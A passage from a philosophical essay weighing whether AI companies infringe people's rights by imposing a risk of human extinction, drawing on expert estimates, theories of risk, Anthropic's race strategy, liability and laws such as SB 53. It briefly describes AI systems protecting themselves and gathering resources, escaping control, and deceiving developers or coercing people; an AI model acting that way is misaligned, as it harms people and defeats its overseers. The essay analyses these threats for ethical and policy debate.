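AI companies are much easier to notice than Fortune. They work on their systems for months or years, and some of their own researchers say publicly that AI could kill everyone. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company. The headline of *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, in Tom's Hardware, quotes the researcher's accusation that AI companies are "gambling with our lives" and gives a colleague's estimate that the chance of AI killing all humans in the next ten years is above 10 per cent. According to Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026), the colleague, Evan Hubinger, thinks that current risks are low and that the danger lies in a future without proper safeguards.

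Other estimates vary widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which experts estimated how likely AI is to kill more than a tenth of the world's people within a five-year period. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures rise to 1 and 10 per cent. The individual estimates listed in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) vary even more, from below 0.01 per cent, by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy.

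In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5 per cent to human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The middle 90 per cent of their answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the same question to 241 AI models, whose answers clustered much more closely around 10 per cent. Kauk suspects that the models were mostly repeating an average of what people have written, so their agreement is weak evidence about the actual risk.

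These figures also describe different events. Permanent disempowerment might leave everyone alive but with no control over their future. Steigleder's theory covers this directly, because freedom is one of the conditions people need to lead their own lives. But nearly all the earlier cases were about death, so comparisons with them are clearest if we consider only AI that might kill.

### Ten thousand Sunday drives

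McCarthy's Sunday driver exposes Jones to a one-in-a-million risk of death. A system with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone exposes Jones to 10,000 times that risk. The driver would have to pass the house every Sunday for about 190 years to impose the same risk. If the chance is 10 per cent, the system is as dangerous to Jones as one round of Russian roulette with one bullet in ten chambers.

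Even the lowest of the experts' medians is well above the risk from a drive. If a catastrophe killed only a tenth of the world's people, and everyone was equally likely to be among them, each person's risk by 2030 would be

0.0008 × 0.1 = 0.00008

or 80 drives' worth.

These estimates are for AI as a whole, but a claim is always against a particular person or company. To see what each theory implies, suppose that one company is about to build a system that carries all of this risk. Whether a real company can defend itself by saying that its rivals would create the danger anyway is a separate question.

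The system also differs from the drive in that its risks to different people are linked. If each of eight billion people faced an independent 1 per cent risk of death, about 80 million of them would almost certainly die. With AI, most likely nobody would die, but if anyone did, nearly everyone might. The expected number of deaths is still 80 million. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025) describes AI catastrophe as a dependent risk, in which the outcome is close to all or nothing.

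The poisoned river was a problem for thresholds because it was very likely to harm someone but very unlikely to harm any particular person. That problem doesn't arise when everyone would die together, because the chance that someone dies is then no higher than the chance that Jones does. But the usual remedy of compensation is also lost, because no one would be left to compensate the victims.

### Can a driver object to AI?

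In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker argues that people who believe in duties rather than consequences can hardly oppose artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people, "without hypocrisy". Developing AGI would make deaths possible but not certain, as we all do when we drive to work or talk to someone while we have the flu. So an act isn't wrong just because it might kill people. Decker also says that once people start arguing about which probabilities are acceptable, they have accepted consequentialism.

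The first part of this argument is the paralysis problem again. It works against anyone who thinks that people have an absolute right against every risk, but few believers in rights think that, and the rest can point to the size of the risk. A woman who drives past a school at 20 miles an hour can object without hypocrisy to someone who does it at 100, and the gap between the risk from a drive and a 1 per cent risk of death is much larger.

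The second part is mistaken, because using probabilities does not by itself make someone a consequentialist. That depends on how they use them. McCarthy uses probabilities to measure how much a risk burdens Jones, but he can still forbid a broadcast game of Russian roulette, however large its audience. Ex ante contractualists use probabilities to give a factory's neighbours a veto that a consequentialist would deny them.

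Decker's argument does show that people who object to AI on grounds of rights need an estimate of the risk. They also need a principle that forbids building the system but permits driving. If a system has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, each person faces the same risk from it as Jones faces from the Sunday driver. The objector would then have to rely on something other than the size of that risk, such as the number of people in danger or what they get in return.

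Decker also points out that everyone will die anyway, so extinction only makes people die sooner. But the sleeping housemate will die anyway too, and that doesn't excuse the roulette player.

### Are the benefits good enough?

When philosophers proposed the main answers to the problem of risk, they did not apply them to AI, so we have to infer their verdicts on it from what they wrote about driving, revolvers and factories. Curran's work is an exception, but it is about whom we should help rather than whom we may endanger.

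McCarthy's trade-off rule has its clearest implication when the system imposes a 10 per cent risk of death. On the earlier scale, where a death counts as 100,000 bruises, this risk burdens each person as much as 10,000 bruises would. That is the same burden as the dose of radiation that McCarthy thinks no amount of good would normally justify. Unless AI is an exception like self-defence, no amount of good should normally justify the system either.

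At a 1 per cent risk, the burden is 1,000 bruises each, and the verdict depends on how much good the system would do. If the burdens on different people add up, as McCarthy thinks they plausibly do when someone poisons a river, the total is equivalent to 80 million deaths, and the good would have to outweigh that by a wide margin. About 60 million people die every year, so a system that ended most disease could do enough good within several years, but one that mainly wrote software and advertisements could not.

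If the chance of catastrophe is one in a million, each person's burden is equivalent to a tenth of a bruise, and the total is equivalent to 8,000 deaths. Many useful inventions could justify that risk. The company would still infringe everyone's claims. It also could not offer the guarantee of compensation that McCarthy relies on in the case of drivers, because the harm would leave nobody to pay or receive the money.

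### Above the threshold, but on whose estimate?

A probabilistic threshold gives a simpler answer. If people have a claim against any risk of death above one in 500,000, a 1 per cent risk is 5,000 times the threshold. Even 0.01 per cent, which LeCun considers an overestimate, is 50 times the threshold. To escape the claim, a company would need an estimate close to zero, below even the optimistic end of the usual range.

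On Song's version of this view, a company could still appeal to consent, reciprocity or the prevention of disaster. The last is the most promising, since AI might help to stop a pandemic. But the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought that if AI progressed rapidly, it would account for about two-thirds of the risk of global catastrophe this century, which would make AI itself the main disaster to prevent.

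It is harder to decide whose estimate of the risk to use. Anyone can work out the odds of Russian roulette by counting the chambers, but nobody can do this for AI. Rothbard would probably have said that an event without precedent has no definite probability at all. Whether the risk crosses the threshold has to depend on the evidence rather than on what the company believes, or the most reckless builders would infringe the fewest rights. But informed people read the evidence very differently.

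Steigleder thinks that picking up a pistol from a table and firing it at someone infringes a right even if the magazine is empty, because any reasonable person would have thought that the pistol might be loaded. By the same reasoning, a company cannot defend building potentially catastrophic AI by saying that the optimists may turn out to be right. It needs evidence strong enough to make a reasonable person stop worrying. Without that evidence, building the system would be what Steigleder calls a W-risk, which nobody may impose without a special justification.

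### Would a catastrophe need explaining?

Smith's normic test depends on how surprised we should be by a harm, not on how probable the harm is. Suppose that the company builds its system, the system works, and everybody dies. To apply the test, we have to judge whether this should surprise us as little as the revolver going off or as much as the toaster burning down the house next door.

People who expect the worst think such an AI would be like the revolver in low-risk roulette. Torres (2025), who is sceptical, sets out their reasoning in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*: almost any goal gives a system reason to protect itself and acquire resources, and a system far more intelligent than people could do both at our expense. If this is right, and nobody knows how to give such a system safe goals, then the fact that someone built it would be enough to explain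 why it killed us. The normic risk would therefore be high even if the probability were one in a million, as it is in low-risk roulette.

Sceptics expect that a catastrophe would require a long series of failures, each of which would need explaining. The company would have to miss the warning signs, its safeguards would have to fail, and everyone would have to fail to switch the system off. If a thief stole the system and used it to make a plague, we would also have to mention the thief to explain the deaths, and the company would not be fully responsible for them.

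In Smith's radon example, a high radon level was abnormal only because a thorough test had been done. This suggests that the company has to establish that a catastrophe would be abnormal. A good record with weaker systems would not be enough if the new system were much more powerful. The company would need tests and safeguards good enough that their failure would be puzzling.

An AI system might meet the normic threshold and still have a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. A system with hundreds of safeguards, each of which rarely fails, resembles the factory with a thousand tested valves, any one of which could kill B. Smith suggests that people might have rights against both kinds of high risk, normic and probabilistic. Such rights would rule out this system, and potentially catastrophic AI is a strong reason to adopt his suggestion.

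### What does everyone get in return?

Under Hansson's rule, a company may expose B to the danger only as part of a fair exchange that works to B's advantage. A small risk is easier to make up for, but the rule applies to every risk, however small.

Decker believes that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Some people surely would, but no company can promise immortality to those who survive. Hansson's rule also requires an advantage for each person exposed, not just for most of them. Jeb, the Amish farmer under the flight path, may not want anything AI can provide, and a woman in a poor country may want a great deal of it but be unable to pay. Both face the same risk of death as the company's shareholders. A company could satisfy the rule only if its system's benefits reached nearly everyone, in fair shares.

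The rule lets anyone who gains nothing veto a project, and here that weakness becomes serious. If a system would cure malaria but had a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone, it would be absurd to forbid it because Jeb gained nothing. Selgelid's more moderate version, which accepts a small amount of unfairness, would avoid this result. But it would do little to justify a system with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, because those who gained nothing would bear an enormous risk for other people's benefit.

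Ex ante contractualists compare people's prospects directly. Suppose that B is 40 and expects to live another 40 years. If the system has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone at once and would otherwise add g years to B's life, B's prospects improve only if

0.9 × (40 + g) > 40

so g must be more than about 4.4 years. A ten-year-old who expects another 70 years would need nearly eight extra years, while a patient with one year left would need only six weeks. At 1 per cent, B needs about five months.

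So the young and healthy have the strongest complaints against building the system, and the sick have the strongest complaints against not building it. Suppose that the system would do nothing for the child but has a 5 per cent chance of giving the patient another 20 years. These are the changes in each person's life expectancy, in years:

| Chance that the system kills everyone | Child | Patient |
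|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | −7 | +0.8 |
| 1 per cent | −0.7 | +0.98 |
| One in a million | −0.00007 (37 minutes) | +1 |

At 10 per cent, the child's complaint is much stronger, and the company may not go ahead. At 1 per cent, the two complaints are similar in strength. At one in a million, the patient's complaint easily outweighs the child's and that of each other person, and contractualists do not add complaints together.

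If Decker were right about immortality, even the child would gain at a 10 per cent risk. But whether the child has a complaint also depends on the alternatives. If the company could offer the same benefits a few years later at a much lower risk, the child could object to the hurry. Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, thinks a delay would probably serve even selfish people better.

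### When complaints are too weak to count

Curran uses a case about a small AI risk to show how far this reasoning can go. A philanthropist can either pay to treat ten dying patients or fund research on AI security. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe, and the research would halve it. On average the research would save 50 lives, but each citizen's risk would fall by only one in two million. Ex ante contractualists therefore have to favour the patients.

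Curran argues that the ex post view doesn't favour the research, even though it focuses on who ends up dead. If the risks were independent, Arthur could expect about 50 more people to die without the research. But here either 100 million people die or nobody does, so the view has to discount each of their complaints almost to nothing. The ex post view is therefore quite permissive about catastrophes, although it threatened to prohibit even making toast.

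In the chapter *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran considers an obvious objection. If a volcano has a 0.05 per cent chance of killing all ten million people in a city, the same reasoning implies that a government should treat one dying man, Donald, instead of making the city safe. Curran admits that this is hard to accept and suggests judging whole programmes instead of single projects, since a government that prepares for many natural disasters can be fairly sure of saving somebody eventually.

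Judging programmes would count against AI companies. Suppose that a company releases six systems a year for ten years, and that each has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.9999^60 ≈ 0.006

or 0.6 per cent. A complaint that looks trivial against any one release is 60 times stronger against the whole series. There is also a difference between Arthur and the company. Arthur fails to remove a danger that he did not create, and most believers in rights think that creating one is harder to justify.

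### Thomson and the person in Hong Kong

Thomson could condemn building a system with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, as she condemns Russian roulette. A company that built one would impose a high risk of death, which would be wrong unless something made it permissible. But the company would infringe nobody's claim unless the catastrophe happened. Until then, the people it endangered could criticise the company, but could not say that it owed it to them to act differently.

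One of Thomson's reasons for denying claims against risk doesn't apply to potentially catastrophic AI. She thought it strange to say that throwing a log onto a highway infringes a claim of someone in Hong Kong. But building such an AI endangers someone in Hong Kong as much as it endangers the company's neighbors, so it isn't strange to say that it infringes a claim of that person.

If the probability of catastrophe is low, Thomson would have to treat AI as she treats the log. The risk to any one person would be too small on its own to make building the system wrong, so its wrongness would depend on whether a legislature had prohibited it. As with the log, this explanation seems incomplete if the company never tried to find out how dangerous its system was.

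### High estimates and low ones

We can compare the answers by asking what each implies about a system with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone and about one with a one-in-a-million chance. These verdicts are all inferences from the theories.

| Answer | What decides the verdict | 10 per cent | One in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off rule | How much good the system does | Almost certainly impermissible | Permissible if the system is very useful |
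| Probabilistic threshold | The risk to each person | Infringes everyone's claims | Infringes no claims |
| Normic threshold | Whether a catastrophe would need special explanation | Depends on the safeguards | Depends on the safeguards |
| Hansson's rule | Whether everyone gets a fair share of the advantages | Impermissible without enormous benefits for all | Impermissible if some people gain nothing |
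| Ex ante contractualism | Each person's prospects under the alternatives | Impermissible unless nearly everyone gains years of life | Permissible if someone has much to gain |
| Thomson's view | Whether the risk is high and unjustified | Wrong, but infringes no claim | Probably not wrong unless illegal |

If the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, nearly all the answers imply that building the system is wrong unless its benefits are extraordinary. They differ mainly on whether the company wrongs anyone. Only the normic threshold might permit building it without such benefits. A company that accepts an estimate like Hubinger's therefore can't avoid the problem by choosing a more convenient theory of rights.

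The theories disagree about a risk of one in a million. A company that lowers its estimate that far meets a probabilistic threshold, but it has not answered a neighbour who asks what she gains from the risk or why nobody tested the safeguards. The theories that let the company proceed also have the uncomfortable implication that an act with 8,000 expected deaths is permissible because no one person's share of the risk is large.

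Most of the experts' medians lie between these two estimates. At around 1 per cent, the threshold still rules out the system, but under the trade-off rule and ex ante contractualism the answer also depends on what the system would do for people and whether they could have it more safely, which forecasts of catastrophe don't cover.

### People who will never exist

All of these answers concern living people. If AI killed everyone, it would also prevent all later generations from existing. Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process in which people die, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of what happens to people in the process. On further-loss views, the state is also bad, because of everything that will never happen. Derek Parfit held a further-loss view. He thought the difference between a catastrophe that kills 99 per cent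 of people and one that kills everyone is much greater than the difference between the first catastrophe and peace.

It is hard to explain in terms of claims why human extinction would be much worse than a catastrophe that killed 99 per cent of people. If eight billion people are alive, such a catastrophe would leave 80 million survivors. Killing them too would infringe 80 million more claims, about 1 per cent of the total. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasted another ten million years. If humanity died out, those people would never exist, so an AI company that caused the extinction would not have infringed any claim of theirs by preventing their birth.

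Finneron-Burns (2020), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong. It would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, make existing people suffer or die, and cause psychological trauma. Only the last two give people now alive a straightforward complaint about what happens to them. Torres quotes Finneron-Burns's conclusion that extinction would not be wrong for a contractualist if it had no involuntary bad effects on current people. On this view, nobody would be wronged if a superintelligent system persuaded everyone, by honest argument, to stop having children, and humanity died out over about 120 years.

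Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), however, argue in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* that contractualism does not rule out an "existential" claim to come into existence. They draw on Parfit's suggestion that existence can be good for a person without being better for them than never existing. One worry is that every couple who decided against another child would then be acting against somebody's claim. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that such claims need not be equivalent to those of people who already exist, but this doesn't explain how someone who never exists can have a claim.

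If AI permanently disempowered humanity without killing it, later generations would still exist and would have to live with the result. Curran grants future people ordinary claims, setting aside the problem that our choices affect who will be born, but concludes that their claims to our help are very weak because almost nothing we do changes the prospects of people in the distant future by much. This reasoning would not apply to a company whose system had a 10 per cent chance of permanently disempowering everyone, since the system would change future people's prospects a great deal.

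Someone who believes in rights can also accept duties that are not owed to anybody. Torres discusses the philosopher Hans Jonas, who thought that human beings are the only creatures we know of that can take moral responsibility, and that we must therefore never destroy the possibility of future human life. This duty could make a small risk of extinction much worse than an equal risk of killing 99 per cent of people. But like Thomson's prohibition on Russian roulette, it is not owed to anyone, so the people now alive would have no claim to compliance.

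## What can AI developers reply, and what would a rights claim require of them?

A real AI company has rivals, employees and reasons for what it does, so it can defend itself in ways the imagined company could not. It can deny that it infringes anyone's claim, or admit the infringement and justify it. Even if the infringement is justified, the company may still owe something, like the person who takes the life-saving drug.

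### "Nobody knows the probability"

A developer can reply that people have claims only against risks above a certain size, and that nobody has shown this risk to be that large, since estimates of it vary so widely. This reply denies that the developer infringes anyone's claim. It doesn't work against the Risk Thesis, which says that imposing any risk infringes a claim, but it might seem to work against a view that sets a threshold.

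However, not knowing which expert is right does not leave a company without an estimate. Suppose a manager is 90 per cent confident that the chance of everyone dying is 0.01 per cent, and gives the remaining 10 per cent to the view that it is 10 per cent. The manager's overall estimate should be

(0.9 × 0.0001) + (0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.01

or about 1 per cent, which is far above a threshold of one in 500,000. Even if the optimists thought there was no risk at all, the manager would have to be more than 99.998 per cent sure that they were right to get below the threshold.

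Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a better argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026). He thinks the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and test their systems, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll, and that the right choices can make it very small. This is plausible, but it makes developers more responsible for the danger. Like a driver who controls how dangerous a trip is, they can hardly claim not to know the odds.

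Anthropic would also find it hard to say that it had no reason to think of the danger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the document it filed before selling shares to the public. Lawyers put remote possibilities in such documents, so the warning is weak evidence that the risk is high, but it shows that the company knew people took the risk seriously.

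### Five companies and thousands of employees

Developers can also say that no single company or employee imposes the whole risk. Suppose, for illustration, that five companies share a 10 per cent risk equally and each has 5,000 employees. Each company's share is 2 per cent, and each employee's is

0.02 ÷ 5,000 = 0.000004

or four of the Sunday driver's trips. If the total risk is 1 per cent, an employee's share is less than half a trip, which is below the threshold. So this reply might show that an ordinary employee infringes no claim. It does much less for the company, whose share is still worth 2,000 trips.

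Dividing a risk in this way can also mislead. If five people shoot a prisoner at the same moment and any one bullet would have killed him, each has done something much worse than a fifth of a killing. And a company acts through its employees, so it can't reduce what it does to B by hiring more of them.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had to think about this when he left the funder Open Philanthropy in November 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. He puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity's future at 10% or more. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive, and that everyone who joins Anthropic should face the fact that the company might help cause human extinction.

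Carlsmith accepts that, to a first approximation, a new employee strengthens whatever the company is already doing, and he does not excuse himself by saying that his share is small. But he thinks that a particular person's work can have the opposite effect, as a safety researcher's might, so that taking the job does good even if the company does harm. He adds that this leaves open whether taking the job is permissible. There he relies mainly on a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows at AI companies are right to work there, which will not persuade readers who don't share it.

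### The benefits

In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He argues that not building AI would deprive people of such benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian states.

Benefits like these can justify infringing a right, but they don't show that no right was infringed. People have not agreed to a risk just because they would gain from it. In Nozick's example, a neighbour who enjoys the street's broadcasts has not agreed to take a turn running them. The argument from benefits also supports building AI at some point rather than as soon as possible, and Amodei himself now wants to slow down.

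Carlsmith thinks the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, do not currently justify the risk any developer would take by building it. In his view, the only viable justification is that someone else may build it anyway.

### "Someone else will build it"

Amodei's version of this justification is that Anthropic makes AI safer than it would otherwise be. He calls the process a "Race to the Top". For example, when people choose Anthropic over its rivals because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

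Suppose that without Anthropic, its rivals would create a 10 per cent risk of killing everyone. With Anthropic setting an example, they create a 6 per cent risk, and Anthropic adds an independent 3 per cent of its own. The total is then

1 − (0.94 × 0.97) ≈ 0.088

or 8.8 per cent, so everyone is safer. If B's claim is only against being made less safe than B would otherwise be, Anthropic does not infringe it. An ex ante contractualist would agree that B has no complaint, at least if nothing safer was possible.

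But this reply works better as a justification than as a denial. Suppose a gang is about to play Russian roulette on the sleeper with two bullets. A knows that the gang will leave if A plays first with one bullet, which would cut the sleeper's risk from one in three to one in six. If A can do nothing else, perhaps A may play. But A would need that justification, and would not have it if A could have woken the sleeper or called the police.

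The excuse also has to be true. If Anthropic's example reduced its rivals' risk only to 8 per cent, because competition made them hurry, the total would be

1 − (0.92 × 0.97) ≈ 0.108

or 10.8 per cent, and everyone would be worse off. Nobody can measure the rivals' risk precisely enough to tell 6 per cent from 8, and the company profits from believing the lower figure.

Some evidence suggests that competition does make AI developers hurry. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, though he thinks Anthropic's record supports its strategy. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) objects that the company draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better safety practices, and that even the best of those practices are inadequate. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*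 (2026) cites a report by the evaluation group METR as evidence that Anthropic's use of AI to build AI has nearly doubled the speed of development.

### A moral rule or a matter of weighing?

Mikhail Samin, who runs the AI Governance and Safety Institute, prompted an online dispute about whether a company may join such a race at all. Some people argued that racing to build something that might kill everyone breaks a moral rule as plain as the one against murder. In their view, the rule still applies when other people break it. If several people plan to murder Bob, you may not murder him first by a method slightly less likely to work.

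Their opponents replied that we have to weigh the consequences. If you don't murder someone, that person normally lives, but if one company stops, another may build the same system and everyone may die anyway. They compared the company to a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a dying patient. But a surgeon needs the patient's consent. Surgeons do operate on unconscious patients in emergencies, but only because they can't ask them, whereas governments can ask the public about AI.

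The two sides also disagreed about what would happen if a company stopped. Supporters of the rule said that closing a business worth billions for fear of killing everyone would make others take the danger seriously, and that a general who calls war inevitable never has to take responsibility for starting one. A defender of weighing compared stopping alone to giving up nuclear weapons while other countries keep theirs. But he or she accepted that if one company could end the danger by stopping, it would be highly reckless to push ahead.

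That concession narrows the disagreement, which is now largely about whether a company could end or greatly reduce the danger by stopping, or by getting others to stop too. Rules and weighing are also less opposed than either side suggested. McCarthy's trade-off rule, for example, combines claims with weighing.

Carlsmith considers the argument that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and that each company should perhaps follow the policy it wants everyone to follow. In such a dilemma, each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if nobody raced. He replies that some developers say they will go ahead regardless, so Anthropic's restraint would not lead them to hold back. But this reply justifies racing only against developers who would go ahead regardless. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk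 of SpaceX both responded favourably when Amodei proposed slowing down. If they meant it, some of the main rivals may be able to reach an agreement.

### Two accounts of Anthropic

In November 2026, the non-profit Center for AI Safety led a public statement against Anthropic. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation, and rejects the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good." Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that more than 1,000 people signed within a week. The signatories include Samin and several moral philosophers, among them Jeff McMahan, R. Jay Wallace and Niko Kolodny.

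In his second essay, from the same month, Amodei calls a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Meanwhile, he wants the industry to slow down, and he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

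The essay and the statement agree that the danger is serious. The statement's charge of hypocrisy does not show that anyone's rights are at stake, because a hypocritical company is no more dangerous to B than a sincere one that builds the same system. Its charge about power is more relevant. If Anthropic will stop only when its own leaders lose confidence, everyone's safety depends partly on their judgement, and nobody outside the company can make them keep their promise to stop. Maheshwari and Nyholm object to risks for this kind of reason. Amodei partly meets the objection by asking for laws that would bind his company.

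### Stopping, reducing the risk and asking the public

If none of these replies succeeds, the company is violating people's rights and must stop, whatever its rivals do. If the reply about rivals succeeds, the company may continue, but only as long as the reply holds true. It must choose the least dangerous course that still restrains its rivals, keep checking that its presence lowers the risk, and work for an agreement that would make its presence unnecessary. Carlsmith does not think Anthropic should shut down alone now, but he thinks a time may come when it should, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

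Reducing the risk is part of any acceptable answer. Amodei proposes laws that provide for risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced systems. Such measures could also help a company show that a catastrophe would need special explanation, as Smith's test requires. They would be more convincing if someone outside the company checked them, and Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

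A company can't ask eight billion people for their consent, and even if it could, one refusal would be enough to stop it. The nearest substitute is permission from a public authority. But the United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, so even a perfectly democratic decision by Congress would leave out nearly everyone at risk. An international agreement could include more of them. Carlsmith thinks that, ideally, no government or group of governments would be able to impose such a risk either, though he doubts this is feasible if anyone ever builds superintelligence.

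Enforcing rights against risk is a job for legislatures, regulators and courts. These rights do not entitle private people to use force against AI companies or their staff. A bystander may grab the revolver because the danger is immediate, anyone can count the chambers and there is no time to call the police. None of this is true of an AI company. Anyone who attacked one would be like Nozick's independents, who punish people on their own unreliable judgement.

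### Paying for a risk that nobody can insure

McCarthy's guarantee of compensation is worthless if nobody survives to claim it, and the threat of damages stops being an effective deterrent long before that point, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. Anthropic sold shares in November 2026 at a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion. At $10 million per death, that would cover 150,000 deaths, so an accident that killed a million people would cost the company no more than one that killed 150,000.

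Insurance does not solve the problem. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

The company could instead pay people in advance. If its system had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, it would owe each person $10, or $80 billion in all, close to the $81 billion the share sale raised. At a 1 per cent risk, it would owe each person $100,000, or $800 trillion in all.

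The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making companies pay for uninsurable risks when their systems cause smaller accidents. In one of his examples, an AI system assigned to recruit people for a drug trial deceives and coerces them into joining. The participants who fall ill can sue for their injuries. But the accident also shows that the developer released a system it could not control, and such a system might have done something far worse. Weil would have courts add punitive damages for that larger risk, so that developers have a reason to reduce it before a catastrophe.

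Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, an expected harm of $80 billion, and a one-in-ten chance of causing a smaller accident through the same fault. To make the developer expect to pay for the larger risk, the court would have to set punitive damages at

$80 billion ÷ 0.1 = $800 billion

A company worth $1.5 trillion might barely survive this. If the chance of killing everyone were 1 per cent, the figure would be $8 quadrillion, more than 5,000 times the company's value. The proposal therefore works best for small risks, and works only if a warning accident comes first. American law would also have to change, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional.

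Weil's proposal also would pay only the victims of the smaller accident, and not everyone else the system endangered. It is a way to make companies reduce the risk, not to compensate all the people exposed to it. Amodei would go less far. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, he says companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed safety regulations. Under that rule, a careful company whose system still injured people would owe them nothing.

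### Duties before any harm

Some laws already impose duties on developers before anyone is hurt. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, including some in which nobody is hurt, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The financial news site The Paypers reported in November 2026 that New York had opened registration under its own law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. The Act requires similar plans, and incident reports within 72 hours.

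A company can violate either law without injuring anyone, whereas a driver is liable for negligence only if someone is injured. But neither law limits how much risk a company may impose, and only the state can sue a developer for violations. The laws therefore resemble the criminal ban on drunk driving more than a right that B could enforce. The fines are also small. A first violation in New York carries a fine of at most $1 million, and Anthropic took in that much every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' figures.

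Four non-profit groups are trying to go further in court. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) sets out their case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. The groups allege that the companies cannot reliably control their systems and have no realistic plan for preventing harm. They are asking a San Francisco court for an injunction, the remedy that Adar and Perry thought courts should use against negligence. But the groups are suing under a statute about unfair business practices, and since 2004 private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property because of such practices. The groups therefore can't rely on the danger alone, even though the case is about the possible death of everyone.
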